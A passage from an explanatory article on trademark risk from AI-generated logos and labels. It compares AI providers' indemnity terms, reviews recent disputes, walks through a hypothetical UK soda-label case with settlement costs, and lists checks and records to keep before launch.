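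A logo or label exists to identify a seller's goods, so the *Rogers* test will rarely help a business that generates one. It may help someone who sells a generated picture that merely contains a mark, but even then the seller can lose. A jury awarded Hermès $133,000 against the MetaBirkins artist, who appealed.

### What the providers' contracts cover

Several providers promise to defend business customers against intellectual property claims over generated content, but most of these indemnities exclude trademark claims, the kind a logo or label is most likely to provoke.

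OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, indemnify customers of its API and of its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, but not against trademark claims based on using the output "in trade or commerce". Google Cloud and Microsoft have nearly the same exclusion. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, goes further and excludes any claim that the customer's use of the output infringes a trademark.

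Adobe (2026) is the exception because it covers trademark claims over images from its own generator, Firefly, for certain team and enterprise plans. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) offer no indemnity and require the user to cover Midjourney's losses.

| Provider | Trademark claims covered? | Use in trade excluded? | What the customer must do to keep cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, in practice | Yes | Use the filters, leave the output unmodified, have rights in the input |
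| Google Cloud | No, in practice | Yes | Use a paid, listed service, leave filters on and the output unmodified, stop after a rights holder's notice |
| Microsoft | No, in practice | Yes | Leave safety systems on, have rights in the input, carry out required safeguards |
| AWS | No | Yes, with all other trademark claims | Enable filters, stop after notice, report claims promptly, keep records |
| Adobe Firefly | Yes, up to US$10,000 | Not expressly, but "context" is | Enter no unlicensed trademarks, leave the output unmodified and uncombined |
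| Midjourney | No | No cover to exclude it from | Not applicable |

Microsoft's announcement of its commitment lists trademark claims as covered but, in the same sentence, excludes those based on trademark use in trade or commerce. That exclusion leaves almost no trademark coverage, since a US owner has to prove that the mark was used in commerce to win. The providers have a reasonable motive for excluding these claims, because they can't know what goods a customer will put a logo on. But a customer who reads only the word "trademark" in the announcement could easily overestimate the coverage.

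Adobe's cover also excludes claims that arise from modifying the image, even in Adobe's own software, from combining it with other material, or from the context of its use. A drinks label needs a product name and goes on a can, so Adobe could raise all three exclusions. A wordless Firefly picture in an advertisement is more likely to be covered. The limit is US$10,000 per output or per set of related claims, which may not pay for much of a lawsuit.

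Coverage also depends on which Adobe document applies. Adobe's *PSLT* (2024) for the Express and Firefly product covers trademark claims with similar exceptions and doesn't itself set the US$10,000 limit, although the customer's main contract may set another. Adobe's (2025) terms for Experience Cloud, its marketing software, exclude trademark claims that arise from use in commerce. Adobe's (2024) product description doesn't cover beta features or other companies' models, even when the customer reaches them through Adobe's software. For lettering filled with generated texture, it covers the texture but not the shapes of the letters, which are probably what a rival would complain about.

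Customers who build their own product on a provider's model have extra duties. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires them to instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test for copied content, and keep a report of the results to produce if there is a claim. It adds no requirements for image generators, so a customer could do everything Microsoft asks without testing for logos.

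These contracts are still useful for copyright claims. If a rival claims that a label copies a protected drawing and confuses buyers, the provider may have to defend the copyright claim. All four cloud providers withdraw cover if the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe. A business that finds a close match in a search and launches anyway would probably lose any cover it had.

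### Few disputes over generated branding

No trademark or trade dress ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve a business that made sales using an AI-generated logo, label or advertisement. The closest disputes are each missing one of these elements.

| Dispute | What it concerned | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic v. Abnormal AI, July 2026 | The security firm's new logo, allegedly too close to Anthropic's | No sign that software generated the logo |
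| Cameo v. OpenAI, October 2025 | The name of a feature in OpenAI's Sora video app | A claim over generated output |
| Model's suit against the retailer Rainbow USA, 2026 | AI-generated marketing pictures | A trademark claim |
| Van Leeuwen v. Rebel, July 2026 | The look of ice cream packaging | AI-generated design |

Axios' *Anthropic sues AI security firm Abnormal over logo* (2026) describes the first case, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Sued for Trademark Infringement Over Sora's 'Cameo' Feature* (2025) describes the second. Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026) reports that in the Rainbow case, a fashion model alleges the retailer exceeded its licence for specified photographs by making synthetic images of her.

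Such conflicts may be more common than the lack of rulings suggests. A trademark owner doesn't have to ask how a rival made its logo, and the rival has little reason to say. Many disputes also end with a letter and a redesign, which leave no public record.

### A drinks label, from search to settlement

Suppose a small English company pays an agency £3,000 to design a label for its new canned rhubarb soda, and the agency makes the picture with an image generator. The label shows a pink heron among green reeds under an arched product name. A rival soda maker has registered a label with a pink flamingo among green reeds, also under an arched name.

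**Clearance.** The company searches the trademark register for its product name, finds nothing and prints 50,000 cans. An image search of the register for the bird would have had a fair chance of finding the rival's label, and the agency could then have drawn a different scene in an afternoon. If the rival had never registered its label, the company might have found it only by looking at the soft drinks on sale in shops.

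**The warning letter.** Six months later, the rival's lawyers send a letter. Such letters can ask for a lot. In a US dispute over colourful skincare bottles, Bubble Beauty demanded that a competitor immediately stop advertising and selling, account for its sales and recall its products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bubble Beauty Levels Baseless Trade Dress Threat, New Suit Says* (2026). The accused company asked a Texas court to declare that it had done nothing wrong, arguing that buyers don't recognise Bubble's packaging as distinctive. The Fashion Law's *Who Owns the Visual Language of Modern Skincare Brands?* (2026) notes that a look is hard to claim when much of an industry has adopted it.

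UK law gives some protection against unjustified threats of a trademark lawsuit. A shop that only stocks the soda could sue over such a threat, and so could the drinks company if it lost business as a result. But the company can't sue over a threat aimed at its own labelling of the cans.

The letter also means the company now knows about the flamingo, so its directors could become personally liable if they carry on and the claim is valid. The company should stop ordering labels, keep every document, and tell its insurer and agency before admitting anything.

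The rival can argue confusion and, if its label is well known, unfair advantage. It can also claim passing off, which requires goodwill among customers, a misleading presentation and resulting damage. The company can point out that the names differ, as they did in the Thatchers case, where the confusion claim failed. It can also argue that a regional soda may not have the reputation needed for an unfair advantage claim. If the rival's registration is more than five years old, the company can make the rival prove that it has been using the mark.

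In the US, the rival could rely on trade dress even without a registration. The Van Leeuwen ruling suggests how precisely it would have to describe the look. The court accepted a definition with four elements, including "primarily pastel" colours and a "minimalist design aesthetic", and reasoned that minimalism can be measured by the share of empty space (Mayer Brown, 2026). It found the look consistent across 37 flavours, although a few pints used other colours. Rebel argued that the design was functional, but the court found that most competitors don't use minimalist packaging and instead show, for example, vanilla beans or mint leaves (Brooks Kushman, 2026).

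The agency's prompts could decide the outcome. If a designer uploaded the rival's can as a reference, that file would be as damaging as Aldi's email to its design agency. If the prompt mentioned only a heron and rhubarb, it would help the company on intent, but buyers could still be confused.

**Recovery.** The company settles, because a trial would cost more than the soda earns.

| Cost | Amount |
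|---|---|
| Payment to the rival | £12,000 |
| Lawyers | £8,000 |
| Relabelling unsold cans | £3,000 |
| New label | £2,000 |
| Total | £25,000 |

What the agency owes the company depends mostly on their contract. A full indemnity would cover the £25,000, if the agency has the money. Many contracts limit liability to the fee, in which case the company would recover £3,000 and have to pay the other £22,000 itself. If the contract doesn't address liability, the company would have to show that the agency failed to take reasonable care, for example by tracing a competitor's label and not mentioning it.

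The provider will probably pay nothing. Its customer is the agency, so the drinks company has no indemnity to claim under. The agency could try to recover its own loss from the provider, but most of the contracts exclude trademark claims over labels in use, and Adobe could point to the added name.

### Checks before launch and records to keep

The right amount of checking depends on what a mistake would cost to undo. A business can delete a social media post in a minute, so one careful look for recognisable brands may be enough. Cans, moulds and a national advertising campaign justify more:

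1. Look at the image for known brands, or ask a vision-language model, and repeat this after any edit.
2. Search the name and the picture separately on the register of each country of sale.
3. Put the design beside its 10 or 20 nearest competitors, in shops and online, including any whose labels aren't registered.
4. Ask a trademark lawyer about anything close, and about any mark that the business plans to build its name on.

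If these checks cost £1,000 in the soda example, they pay for themselves when they reduce the chance of a £22,000 loss by more than about 4.5 percentage points. The expense would be hard to justify for a one-day market stall but easy to justify for 50,000 cans, particularly when the agency can't say what reference pictures it used.

Good records help to show where a design came from. Van Leeuwen's design studio, Pentagram, had kept every iteration of its pint and logo, and those files became key evidence in the case. For a generated design, the useful records are:

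- prompts, uploaded references and the rejected versions
- the generator's name and version, the date, and the filter settings
- the original output, before anyone edited it, since most indemnities cover only unmodified output
- search results, with dates and the reason for going ahead
- the provider's terms on the day of generation, because providers revise them often

AWS makes its indemnity conditional on records sufficient to judge whether the customer qualifies. Records also help a business prove it owns the design, although concern about ownership can be overstated. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Ability to Copy IP Means More Work All Around* warns that a generated logo's unclear origins could put a trademark registration at risk, but US trademark rights come from using a mark, not from drawing it. Uncertain authorship is a more direct problem for copyright, which doesn't protect purely AI-made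 material.

Careful records can also count against the business that kept them if they include a prompt asking for something like the market leader's label. It is better to change the design before launch than to delete the prompt after a warning letter arrives, because the deletion could lead a court to assume that the prompt was damaging.
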